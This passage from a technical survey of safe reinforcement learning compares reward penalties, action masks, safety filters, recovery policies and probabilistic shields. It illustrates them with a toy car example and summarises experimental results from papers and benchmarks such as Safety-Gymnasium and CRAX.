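Knowing which states are unsafe helps only if it changes what the agent does. At $(2,2)$, the car earns more reward by holding its speed than by braking. Holding speed causes no crash on that step, but it takes the car to the dead end $(0,2)$. The table shows what five common mechanisms do when the agent's policy favours holding speed at $(2,2)$, ordered from least to most control taken away from the policy.

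| Mechanism | Effect at $(2,2)$ | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | The car holds its speed, and the agent loses reward | Training only |
| Expected-cost constraint | The car holds its speed, and the price of cost rises if the average exceeds the limit | Training only |
| Action mask | The policy can choose only braking | Training, deployment or both |
| Replacement or projection | The policy chooses to hold speed, and a filter brakes instead | Training, deployment or both |
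| Handover | A separate recovery policy takes over and brakes | Training, deployment or both |

### Making unsafe actions unprofitable

With a reward penalty, the agent trains on $R(s,a) - \lambda C(s)$, where $C$ is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere. An engineer who knows the dead ends can apply the penalty when the car enters $(0,2)$ instead of when it crashes, so the agent loses reward on the step where it makes the mistake.

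The penalty still has to be large enough. Suppose a crash ends the run, but the agent keeps the reward for the cells it moved. With $\gamma = 0.9$, holding speed at $(2,2)$ and then accelerating into the wall returns $2 + 0.9 \times 3 = 4.7$. The best safe course is to approach the wall slowly, which returns $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$. If the penalty for entering $(0,2)$ is less than 2.8, the agent learns to crash.

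An expected-cost constraint adjusts $\lambda$ automatically, but it limits only the average cost. Neither mechanism checks the agent's actions after training, so a network that generalises badly can still hold speed at $(2,2)$.

### Removing and replacing actions

An action mask removes every action that could lead out of the safe set. At $(2,2)$ it leaves only braking, since the car would hit the wall immediately if it accelerated. Across the car's 20 safe states, the mask removes 15 of the 51 possible choices. Eight of those 15 cause no crash on the next step, so a mask that checked only for immediate crashes would permit them.

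A replacement filter lets the policy choose any action, then swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one. The substitute can be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, whereas a mask requires one that can accept a list of permitted actions.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a tool that computes either kind of shield and adds it to ordinary training code. The user supplies a model of the environment in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems, and specifies what must never happen. For every state and action, TempestPy computes the probability of failure if the agent takes that action and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The user sets the highest acceptable risk and wraps the environment in a few lines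 of Python, using Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and environments. If every action in a state exceeds the limit, the shield permits only the least risky ones, so the agent always has an available action.

Pranger and Könighofer tested masks in two small grid worlds built in MiniGridSafe, their extension of the MiniGrid library, with five runs per setting. In one world, the agent had to reach a goal across slippery tiles that pushed it towards lava with probability 0.1. With masks set to risk limits of 1% and 0.1%, the agent earned high reward early in training and seldom fell into the lava. Without a mask, it also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

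In the other world, an opponent patrolled a fixed route. TempestPy computed the shield with a risk limit of zero, assuming the opponent would make the worst possible moves. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. Without the shield, the agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively, and its reward stayed low.

These tests favour the shield in one respect, because MiniGridSafe generates the PRISM model from the environment, so the two always match. For other environments, someone has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. TempestPy also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces.

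### Handing over to a recovery policy

When no model exists, a learned critic can trigger an intervention and a learned policy can select the action. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained one policy for the task and another for recovery, a pair that Zhang and colleagues later adapted. A safety critic estimates the risk that a proposed action will lead to a violation under the agent's current behaviour, and the recovery policy takes over when that risk exceeds a threshold. The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded violations, then keep learning during the task.

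When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, Thananjeyan and colleagues record the action the task policy proposed, together with the outcome that followed. Suppose the task policy proposes holding speed at $(2,2)$, but the recovery policy brakes, which takes the car to $(1,1)$ for a reward of 1. The training record then lists holding speed as the action that led to $(1,1)$. If it listed braking instead, the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might repeat it indefinitely. Without this relabelling, their agent rarely completed its task.

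The Recovery RL paper compared its method with five earlier safe learning methods on six simulated tasks. Four involved navigation, one of them from images, and two involved lifting a block from among others without toppling any. Each method's score was its number of successes plus 1, divided by its number of violations plus 1. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. Another test used a real robot arm that had to steer around obstacles using an overhead camera. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best.

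This ratio favors caution. An agent with 20 successes and no violations scores 21, while one with 100 successes and nine violations scores 10.1. In the block-lifting task without a moving obstacle, however, Recovery RL had both the most successes and the fewest violations. Its recovery policy used a learned model to plan ahead. A recovery policy without a model did much worse on the block tasks.

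Training on recorded violations beforehand made a large difference, but 1,000 recorded steps worked well, compared with the 20,000 used in the main experiment. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the signal that activates the recovery policy could also call a human supervisor. But a supervisor can help only if the signal comes while the violation can still be avoided.

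### Does filtering interfere with learning?

Oh and colleagues describe two versions of the objection that an agent is unlikely to learn well if a filter keeps overriding its actions. One is that hard limits during training interfere with learning and lower the reward that the final policy can reach. The other is that a policy unaware of the filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, so that the robot oscillates between the policy's actions and the filter's corrections.

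Their reply is to treat the filter as part of the environment. Let $\Omega^*$ be the maximal controlled-invariant set, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contain the actions whose every possible outcome from $s$ lies in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ satisfies two conditions for every state in $\Omega^*$:

- its output $\phi(s,a)$ is always in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$;
- if $a$ is already in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, then $\phi(s,a) = a$.

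In the filtered decision process, an agent that chooses $a$ receives the reward and the next state that $\phi(s,a)$ produces. Oh and colleagues prove three things about it:

1. *Safety.* The agent never leaves $\Omega^*$, even during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
2. *Convergence.* An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process.
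3. *Optimality.* If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered process, then the same policy with the same filter comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any policy can earn without ever risking failure.

The theorem assumes that every run starts in $\Omega^*$, that the transition rules and rewards stay the same over time, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists. For the algorithm to converge, its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, must also hold in the filtered process.

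Safety follows from the filter's first condition, and convergence holds because the filtered process is itself an ordinary MDP. For optimality, the key step is that the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Choosing the best action and filtering it therefore gives the same value as choosing the best safe action:

$$\max_{a \in A}\big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)]\big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]\big\}.$$

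At $(2,2)$, for example, the filter turns all three choices into braking, so a Q-table that has finished learning gives each of them the value 1.9. The filter has to stay on after training because these equal values give the agent no reason to prefer braking, and without the filter the car may hold its speed and crash.

The theorem compares the agent only with policies that never risk failure. If the car's brakes fail one time in a hundred, the perfect filter keeps the car parked, and the theorem still holds because no risk-free policy does better. The theorem does not cover a filter that blocks some safe actions, and such a filter may reduce the reward. It also does not cover how long learning takes.

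### Testing the theorem in simulation

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. A two-wheeled robot either drove to a goal between pillars or circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. Both filters used a fallback policy and a worst-margin critic trained with Fisac and colleagues' reachability method. The value-based filter relied on the critic's score. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the simulated robot nearly stopped without a violation.

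Across five training runs on each task, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations. The value-based filter allowed some because the critic made errors, but fewer than standard SAC, with runs that ended at a violation, or CPO, which limits expected cost. With either filter, the final reward was at least as high as with SAC or CPO. On the circling task, the agent with the rollout-based filter also learned fastest and earned the most reward. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept it from wasting time on collisions with the wall, which are common when a robot tries to circle at high speed.

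At least for two tasks, these results are better evidence against the practical objection than they are a test of the theorem, because neither filter was perfect. The rollout-based filter rejects a safe action whenever its fallback policy can't bring the agent to a stop afterwards, even if a better fallback policy could. The filters' safety policy also had to be trained first, for 2 million steps in the simulator, which is 13 to 20 times as many as the agents then spent learning their tasks. The violation counts cover only the task training.

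### When many proposals become one action

An optimal policy in the filtered process may still be hard to find. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study filters that replace an unsafe action $u$ with the closest safe one:

$$\Phi(s,u) = \arg\min_{\tilde u\ \text{safe in}\ s} \tfrac12\lVert \tilde u - u\rVert^2.$$

Suppose a car can safely accelerate by up to 0.5. If the policy proposes 1, 2 or 3, the filter reduces the acceleration to 0.5, so all three proposals produce the same motion and the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

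It causes trouble because many algorithms for continuous actions improve the policy by following the slope of a critic. The true value of a proposal is constant above 0.5, so the slope there is zero and doesn't move the policy down towards 0.2. When an action has several components, the slope is zero only in the direction perpendicular to the edge of the safe region, so the policy can still improve along the edge.

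The severity depends on where the engineer puts the filter. If the filter is part of the environment, as in Oh and colleagues' approach, the critic scores the proposals. An exact critic would be flat above 0.5, but a neural network's errors usually leave some slope. If the filter is part of the policy, the critic scores the filtered actions, and the algorithm multiplies the critic's slope by the derivative of the projection. That derivative is zero for every proposal above 0.5, however inaccurate the critic is.

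Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable values are the same in both arrangements, so any difference between them comes from learning. For algorithms that choose actions at random and learn a value for each state rather than for each action, even the updates are identical.

They compared the arrangements on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, navigating past obstacles and managing a building's energy use, with seven training runs each. With TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy, the filter in the environment clearly did better on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

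The usual remedy is to subtract $w\lVert u - \Phi(s,u)\rVert^2$ from the reward. In the car example, the penalty is $2.25w$ for a proposal of 2 and $0.25w$ for a proposal of 1, which pushes the policy towards the safe range. In principle this penalty doesn't lower the best achievable reward, because the best safe policy can propose its actions directly and never trigger the filter. But a policy that explores at random will sometimes cross the boundary, so the penalty can steer it away from good actions near the boundary. In the navigation task, where the best path runs close to obstacles, all the remedies slightly reduced the reward of an algorithm with a random policy. Large values of $w$ also hurt performance on the pendulum.

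Markgraf and colleagues tested two methods for improving training with a filter in the policy. One adds the squared distance to the policy's training loss, and the other trains a second critic to predict future penalties. With TD3, both methods improved the results on all four tasks, and on each task at least one of them matched or beat the filter in the environment with its own penalty. However, they needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time, and the comparison used the best of four penalty weights for each method.

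### A learned backup with a guarantee

The filters in these tests need a safe set, which is hard to compute for a system with many state variables. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, a method that avoids computing the full set. It starts with a small base set around a steady state, such as a drone hovering. A simple controller provably keeps the system inside this base set. PS2-RL then trains a backup policy to reach the base set as quickly as possible without a failure. A backup run that arrives safely after $N$ steps scores $\beta^N$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and any other run scores 0.

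A state is safe if the backup policy reaches the base set from it within a fixed time without failing on the way. For the car, let the base set be the six standstill states and let the backup policy always brake. With a limit of two steps, the backup stops the car in time from 17 states. With three steps, it does so from all 20 safe states. A backup that holds the car's speed for one step before braking would stop it in time from only 14 states, however long the limit. A poor backup policy therefore makes the method more restrictive but not less safe, so a neural network can serve as the backup without being verified.

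PS2-RL then trains the task policy with a projection layer as its last step. At each moment, the layer simulates the backup path from the current state and picks the action $u$ closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

$$D_{t}(u) + \alpha(h_{t}) \ge 0$$

at every point $t$ on that path. Here $h_t$ is the safety margin at that point, $D_t(u)$ is the rate at which $u$ changes it, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. If $\alpha(h) = 2h$, for instance, a margin of half a metre may shrink by at most 1 metre per second, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. A similar condition ensures that the backup path still ends in the base set.

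Yun and colleagues prove that the layer keeps any task policy safe, even an untrained one. The proof assumes exact, deterministic equations of motion in which the control inputs enter linearly. It also assumes that the system starts in a state from which the backup works and that the controller updates fast enough.

The tests of PS2-RL used two simulated tasks with target paths designed to leave the safe region. A wheeled robot had to follow a curve that swings 2.5 metres to each side while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre. A quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a vertical loop that reaches a height of 3.5 metres, under a ceiling at 3 metres. The table shows the share of safe episodes and the typical tracking error over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

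| Method | Robot, safe | Robot, sideways error | Quadrotor, safe | Quadrotor, position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC with a cost constraint | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

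A high penalty was almost as safe as the projection layer here, but it roughly doubled the tracking error. The learned backup mattered as much as the layer. It could recover the quadrotor from 69.3% of the tested states near the ceiling, compared with 35.5% for the hand-designed backup. The layer could therefore let the quadrotor fly closer to its target path.

When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from the trained quadrotor policy, none of its episodes were safe. The policy had learned to rely on the layer, much as the car's Q-table relies on its filter. When they trained a policy without the layer and added it afterwards, every episode was safe, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse. Training with the filter therefore improved performance, in line with Oh and colleagues' advice. However, PS2-RL puts the filter inside the policy, and this comparison doesn't show whether treating the filter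 as part of the environment would have worked as well.

The layer takes 0.62 milliseconds per decision for the quadrotor, and the computation it needs doesn't grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as a grid's does. But it depends on the equations of motion at every step, so worn brakes would undermine it just as they undermine the exact methods. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, safety rules based on camera images, and tests on real hardware to future work.

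## What can a shield guarantee when outcomes are random and the model is estimated?

If the car's brakes can fail, the perfect filter from the previous section keeps it parked forever, because driving always carries some risk. An engineer would usually prefer a weaker guarantee, such as a crash in at most 5% of drives. Enforcing that limit is much harder for a shield than banning all risk, even if the engineer knows every transition probability exactly.

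### When no risk is acceptable

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning from earlier work on controllers. The engineer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. The rule can set a fixed limit, such as a minimum water level in a tank, or depend on history, such as requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens.

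A program translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks the relevant history (here, how long the valve has been open). The program then combines the automaton with a coarse model of the environment and works out which states to avoid, treating the environment as an opponent. The model needs no probabilities and can omit details that don't affect the rule, but it must include everything the real environment might do.

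Heck and colleagues define two properties that an ideal shield would have:

- *Strong safety.* Whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded agent's probability of failure stays within the limit.
- *Strong permissiveness.* If a policy already stays within the limit, the shield never changes its actions.

The classical shield has both when the limit is zero. A policy is free of risk exactly when none of its actions can lead out of the safe set, so the shield can check each action separately.

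However, when every action carries a small risk, the classical shield blocks almost all of them, even where a crash would require several brake failures in a row.

### How acceptable risks add up

The δ-shield, which Jansen and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares each action with the safest alternative. Let $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ be the probability of failure if the agent takes action $a$ and then acts as safely as possible. As before, $V_{\min}(s)$ is the lowest achievable probability of failure from $s$. The shield permits the action if

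$$\delta\, Q_{\min}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s).$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, for example, an action may at most double the risk.

An example from Heck and colleagues shows why a δ-shield doesn't enforce an overall limit on risk. An agent meets three hazards in turn, each with a 10% chance of causing a failure. It can bypass both of the first two but not the last, so its lowest achievable risk is 10%. Facing one avoidable hazard raises the total risk to $1-0.9^2 = 19\%$, which is within a limit of 20%. At each avoidable hazard, the δ-shield compares 19% with 10% and permits the agent to face the hazard. An agent that faces all three fails with probability $1-0.9^3 = 27.1\%$, which exceeds the limit.

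The rule can even permit a single action that breaks the limit. If the safest action has a risk of 20% and another has a risk of 40%, the shield permits both. But if the lowest achievable risk is zero, the shield blocks every risky action, however high the limit, because twice zero is zero. An additive version limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest achievable risk, instead of their ratio.

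### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A shield with a memory could add up the risks that the agent has taken so far. Heck and colleagues prove that even this isn't enough. Suppose a signal sends the car down the left or the right road with equal probability. On either road, the car can stop safely or drive on and crash for certain. The limit is a 50% chance of a crash. Consider three policies:

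- *Left only* crashes on the left road and stops on the right.
- *Right only* crashes on the right road and stops on the left.
- *Always* crashes on both.

The shield knows what has happened so far and which action the agent proposes now, but not what the agent would have done on the other road. The proof takes four steps:

1. *Left only* crashes in half of all drives, which is within the limit. A fully permissive shield must therefore let it crash on the left road.
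2. For the same reason, the shield must let *right only* crash on the right road.
3. On the left road, *always* has the same history and proposes the same action as *left only*, so the shield must permit the crash. On the right road, it must do so because *always* looks the same as *right only*.
4. The shield therefore never changes *always*, which crashes in every drive, so the shield isn't safe.

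The result holds for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. With a limit of 5%, for example, the car could reach the fork in 5% of drives, crash before it in 2.5%, and stop safely in the rest. The total crash rate then stays within 5% exactly when at most half the cars that reach the fork crash there. The theorem rules out any single method that produces an ideal shield for every environment, though each environment may still have one.

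### Dividing the risk in advance

A shield has to assume something about the branches that the agent didn't take. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It adds up the extra risk along the path so far,

$$\sum_k \Pr(\text{reaching step } k)\,\big[Q_{\min}(s_k,a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big],$$

and permits an action while this sum is at most $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$, where $\nu$ is the limit and $s_0$ the starting state. A crash on the left road adds $0.5 \times (1-0) = 0.5$, which is just acceptable, and so does a crash on the right road. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it lets *always* crash every time. It guarantees only that the agent's behaviour so far is consistent with some safe policy.

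The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else. Let $V_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ be the highest possible probabilities of failure. The shield adds up how far the agent's choices have reduced the worst case,

$$\sum_k \Pr(\text{reaching step } k)\,\big[V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k,a_k)\big],$$

and permits a risky action only if the sum is at least $V_{\max}(s_0)-\nu$. At the fork it needs 0.5, and crashing contributes nothing, so the shield blocks the crash on both roads. It always enforces the limit but wastes the entire risk allowance.

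A saturated shield is safe and can't permit any further policy without becoming unsafe. At the fork, one such shield permits a crash only on the left road and another only on the right. Others permit a crash with probability at most $p$ on the left and $1-p$ on the right, so the total crash probability is at most $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their general proof doesn't show how to compute one.

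They approximate one from examples of the agent's behaviour. The offline construction starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's choices:

1. Take the next choice in the log, together with the history that led to it.
2. Suppose the shield also permitted this choice, and compute the highest failure probability of any policy it would then let through.
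3. Keep the new permission if this probability is within the limit. Otherwise, discard it.

The shield's decisions depend on the order of the log. If a crash on the left road is listed first, the shield permits that crash and later refuses the one on the right road. With more data, the shield approaches a saturated shield.

The online construction needs no log. It starts with the same cautious shield and adds permissions after each episode, based on what the agent proposed, so it blocks a risky choice the first time but may permit it in later episodes. Adding permissions during an episode would be faster but unsafe. If *always* proposed crashing on the left road, the shield would permit it because it hadn't yet permitted a crash on the right. The same would happen on the right road, so the car would crash on either road.

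### How much freedom the guarantee leaves

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models: a slippery corridor beside a pit (15 states), a battery-powered device that serves requests (797 states), and two drone-delivery grids (1,859 and about 87,000 states). In each model, they shielded a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent and a random agent. The table shows the results for the greedy agents with a limit of 20%. The first figure in each pair is the probability of failure, and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

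| Model | Failures, no shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Battery | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Small drone grid | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone grid | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

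The δ-shield had no effect in two of the models, and the agent broke the limit in both. In the large drone grid, it was safer and more permissive than the constructed shields, but it did not guarantee this in advance. The corridor is a small example of what the impossibility theorem implies, because the offline shield blocked 3% of the agent's choices even though the agent was already within the limit without a shield.

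These gains depend on a generous limit. At the strictest limits, 5% in the corridor and 1% elsewhere, the offline shield left unchanged at most about two percentage points more of the greedy agents' choices than the classical shield did. Neither extreme assumption worked well. The pessimistic shield permitted almost nothing that the classical shield blocked, while the optimistic shield let the random agent fail with probability 78% in the large drone grid, even with a limit of 1%.

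The shields were fast enough to be practical. With episodes of 50 steps, the online shield handled 700 to 1,800 decisions per second and the classical one 2,200 to 2,900, including simulation time. The constructed shields used up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory. Offline shields based on one million steps of behaviour were usually close to their final permissiveness after 40,000. A version that stored permissions by state alone, without history, worked well for the battery, leaving 92% of choices unchanged, but did no better than the classical shield in the large drone grid.

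### Replacing exact probabilities with intervals

All these guarantees assume exact transition probabilities. An engineer could estimate them from simulator data, but a shield that treats the estimates as exact may exceed its risk limit if the estimated risk is too low. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead computes an interval for each probability and builds a shield that is safe for every combination of probabilities within the intervals.

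They use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for estimating proportions. If the brakes work in all of 50 tests, the 95% interval for their failure probability runs from 0 to 7.1%. After 500 successful tests, the upper end is 0.7%. But a model contains many probabilities, and the shield is reliable only if every interval contains the true probability. For 95% confidence in 100 intervals at once, each needs 99.95% confidence, which raises the upper end after 50 tests from 7.1% to about 15%.

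No number of successful tests proves that a failure is impossible. The shield therefore needs either a list of possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that can occur. For example, if brakes that can fail have at least a 1% chance of failing in each test, 368 tests without a failure would rule out brake failure at the 95% level used for a single interval.

The shield handles the fork with a risk budget. The agent starts with a budget equal to the limit. With each action, it also assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every possible next state, which must be at least an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk there. The shield accepts the choice if

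$$\max_{P}\ \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \le y,$$

where $y$ is the current budget and the maximum covers all probabilities within the intervals. When the agent reaches $s'$, its budget becomes $v(s')$.

At the fork, *left only* assigns a budget of 1 to the left road and 0 to the right, for an average of 0.5. *Right only* does the opposite. *Always* would need 1 on both roads, which the shield rejects because the average would be 1. Budgeting risk this way lets Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield accepts is safe and that, if the upper bounds on risk are exact, the shield can accommodate every policy that is safe throughout the intervals. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which covers shields that receive only the action and the history. Here the agent must also commit to how it divides the risk before the signal changes, so the shield can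 distinguish *left only* from *always* on the left road.

The limit is guaranteed to hold throughout training and use only if the true probabilities lie within the intervals. They do so with the chosen confidence, which was 95% in the experiments.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and Pacman, using from 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Shields based on plain estimates often broke the limit with small and moderate samples, while the robust shields kept to it. With little data, the robust shields reduced the reward, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were sometimes too wide to build a shield. With more data, the reward approached that of a shield with exact probabilities. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to check a small failure probability closely, so the proof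 is stronger evidence of safety than the tests.

No shield is active during the sampling. The small car has 60 state-action pairs, so taking 20,000 samples of each would require 1.2 million test steps. Many of those steps would drive the car into the wall, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

### Learning the probabilities on the job

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has to collect its data while it works. The possible transitions are known, but their probabilities are not. Every 1,000 episodes, the algorithm updates its intervals for these probabilities from the transitions recorded so far and computes a new shield.

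This shield permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it permits those within one percentage point of the safest. A robust shield uses the least favourable probabilities in the intervals, while an optimistic shield uses the most favourable. If an action's estimated risk ranges from 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic one permits it.

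A robust shield can prevent the agent from ever learning that a blocked action is harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose a random action on 5% of steps, even if the shield would block it. Without this exception, agents missed better routes in two of the five test environments. But the exception also means that an agent has a 64% chance of making at least one unshielded choice in 20 steps.

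The method therefore guarantees little during training. One of its estimators gives intervals that contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence, but the default estimator has no such guarantee for a finite amount of data. Even with exact probabilities, the shield would not account for risks the agent has already taken, so those risks could add up, as they do with the δ-shield.

In tests with 100 repetitions, the shields still prevented many failures. One task rewarded the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, the agent's final policy failed in 99.2% of episodes. It failed in about 4% with the adaptive shield and 4.5% with an exact shield, which used the true probabilities. But the average reward was only 8.3 with the adaptive shield, compared with 19.9 with the exact one. In an aircraft task, the final policy failed in 8.3% of episodes despite the shield's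 5% threshold, because the shield mostly had to fall back on the least dangerous actions.

The number of steps the shield looks ahead had a large effect. The table shows results for the gravity task and for crossroads, where the agent chooses at the start between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other more rewarding but dangerous.

| Steps ahead | Gravity, reward | Gravity, failures | Crossroads, reward | Crossroads, failures |
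|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% | 9.6 | 40.1% |
| 25 | 22.2 | 21.5% | 9.6 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.6 | 6.9% | 9.6 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.0% | 5.1 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% | 5.1 | 0.0% |

At the crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no better than one that looked six steps ahead.

Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the environment doesn't change. Their algorithm never discards old transitions, so its estimates would be slow to reflect a change such as worn brakes. If the failure rate over 1,000 tests is 1% and the true rate then rises to 20%, another 100 tests would raise the overall average to only about 2.7%.

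### Invariant sets with a confidence level

Counting transitions state by state doesn't work when states are continuous. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, assume that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features $\phi(s,a)$ with unknown weights. For any function $p$ of the next state, there is then a vector $\theta$ such that

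$$\mathbb{E}[p(s')\mid s,a] = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a).$$

Data from one part of the state space can therefore improve predictions in another.

Their aim is a probabilistic counterpart of the controlled-invariant set. From every state in the set, some policy keeps the agent inside it for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The algorithm starts with all states that aren't failures. It estimates $\theta$ by least squares and works backwards from step $N$, using a cautious estimate of the chance of staying inside,

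$$\hat\theta\cdot\phi(s,a) - \beta\,\sigma(s,a),$$

where $\sigma$ is larger for actions unlike those in the data and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. It removes states whose best cautious estimate is below $1-\varepsilon$ and repeats the calculation until the set stops shrinking.

The cautious estimates are valid with confidence $\eta$ for a set chosen in advance. But the algorithm uses the data to choose the set, so it may pick one that looks safe only because of chance errors. Hashimoto and colleagues solve this by testing the finished set on fresh, independent data, with a separate dataset for each of the $N$ steps. An unsafe set then passes with probability at most $1-\eta$. This bound applies to a single test, so with $\eta = 95\%$ and 20 independent tests of unsafe sets, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%.

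The safety probability also depends on how many steps it covers. If $N=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, applying the guarantee repeatedly gives a lower bound of only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$ on the chance of staying in the set for 100 steps. A useful guarantee for a long task needs a large $N$ or a very small $\varepsilon$, and either makes the set harder to certify.

Hashimoto and colleagues ran their experiment on a modified MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They defined failure by limits on position and speed. They used 108 features and a grid of 200 positions by 30 speeds, and trained two standard algorithms, DQN and SARSA, 30 times each with and without the shield.

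| Algorithm | Runs with no violation, unshielded | Shielded | Runs that reached the goal, unshielded | Shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The shield eliminated violations over 4,000 training steps, though SARSA reached the goal slightly less often. This is evidence that the method works in a small problem, but it doesn't test the confidence level. MountainCar's dynamics are deterministic and don't exactly fit the linear model, and Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the strength of the caution term by hand instead of deriving it from $\eta$. The method also needs a set of safe states and actions before the agent takes its first step.

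## How well do the methods perform on benchmarks?

Hashimoto and colleagues tested their shield on their own modified version of MountainCar. Many other methods also have results only on tasks their inventors chose. To compare methods, researchers use benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules.

### From gridworlds to robots

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Leike, Martic and colleagues released in 2017, is a set of small two-dimensional puzzles. Each puzzle has a performance score that the agent never sees, so it can earn a high reward and still do badly. Safety Gym (2019) replaced the puzzles with simulated robots and a penalty for touching hazards. Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium (2023), also includes walking robots that must obey speed limits. HASARD (2025) takes place in a first-person shooter game, where the agent learns from images.

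Of these benchmarks, the gridworlds come closest to testing for dangers that the stated rule doesn't cover. The later benchmarks return a cost signal for every violation they count.

A test of a safe method can report four numbers, which are easy to confuse:

- *Violations during training*, which matter if the agent learns on a real machine.
- *Violations by the finished policy*, which matter if it learns in a simulator.
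- *Return*, the reward the agent earns for its task.
- *Intervention rate*, the share of steps on which a shield or filter overrides the agent.

A low intervention rate can mean that the policy rarely needs correction or that the filter misses most dangers. Safety-Gymnasium and similar benchmarks mainly compare algorithms without a filter, so their standard scores are return and cost.

### CRAX

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. Its benchmark runs on graphics processors, so the evaluation took two weeks. It would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

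CRAX has eight tasks. In three of them, a simple robot reaches goals, circles a point or pushes a block while avoiding hazards. A humanoid has to obey a speed limit in one task and crouch under a height limit in another. A two-legged walker has to step around hazard zones, a six-legged spider has to keep certain feet off the ground, and a robot arm has to reach past hazards. Each task has three difficulty levels, across which the humanoid's speed limit, for example, falls from 1.41 to 0.71 metres per second.

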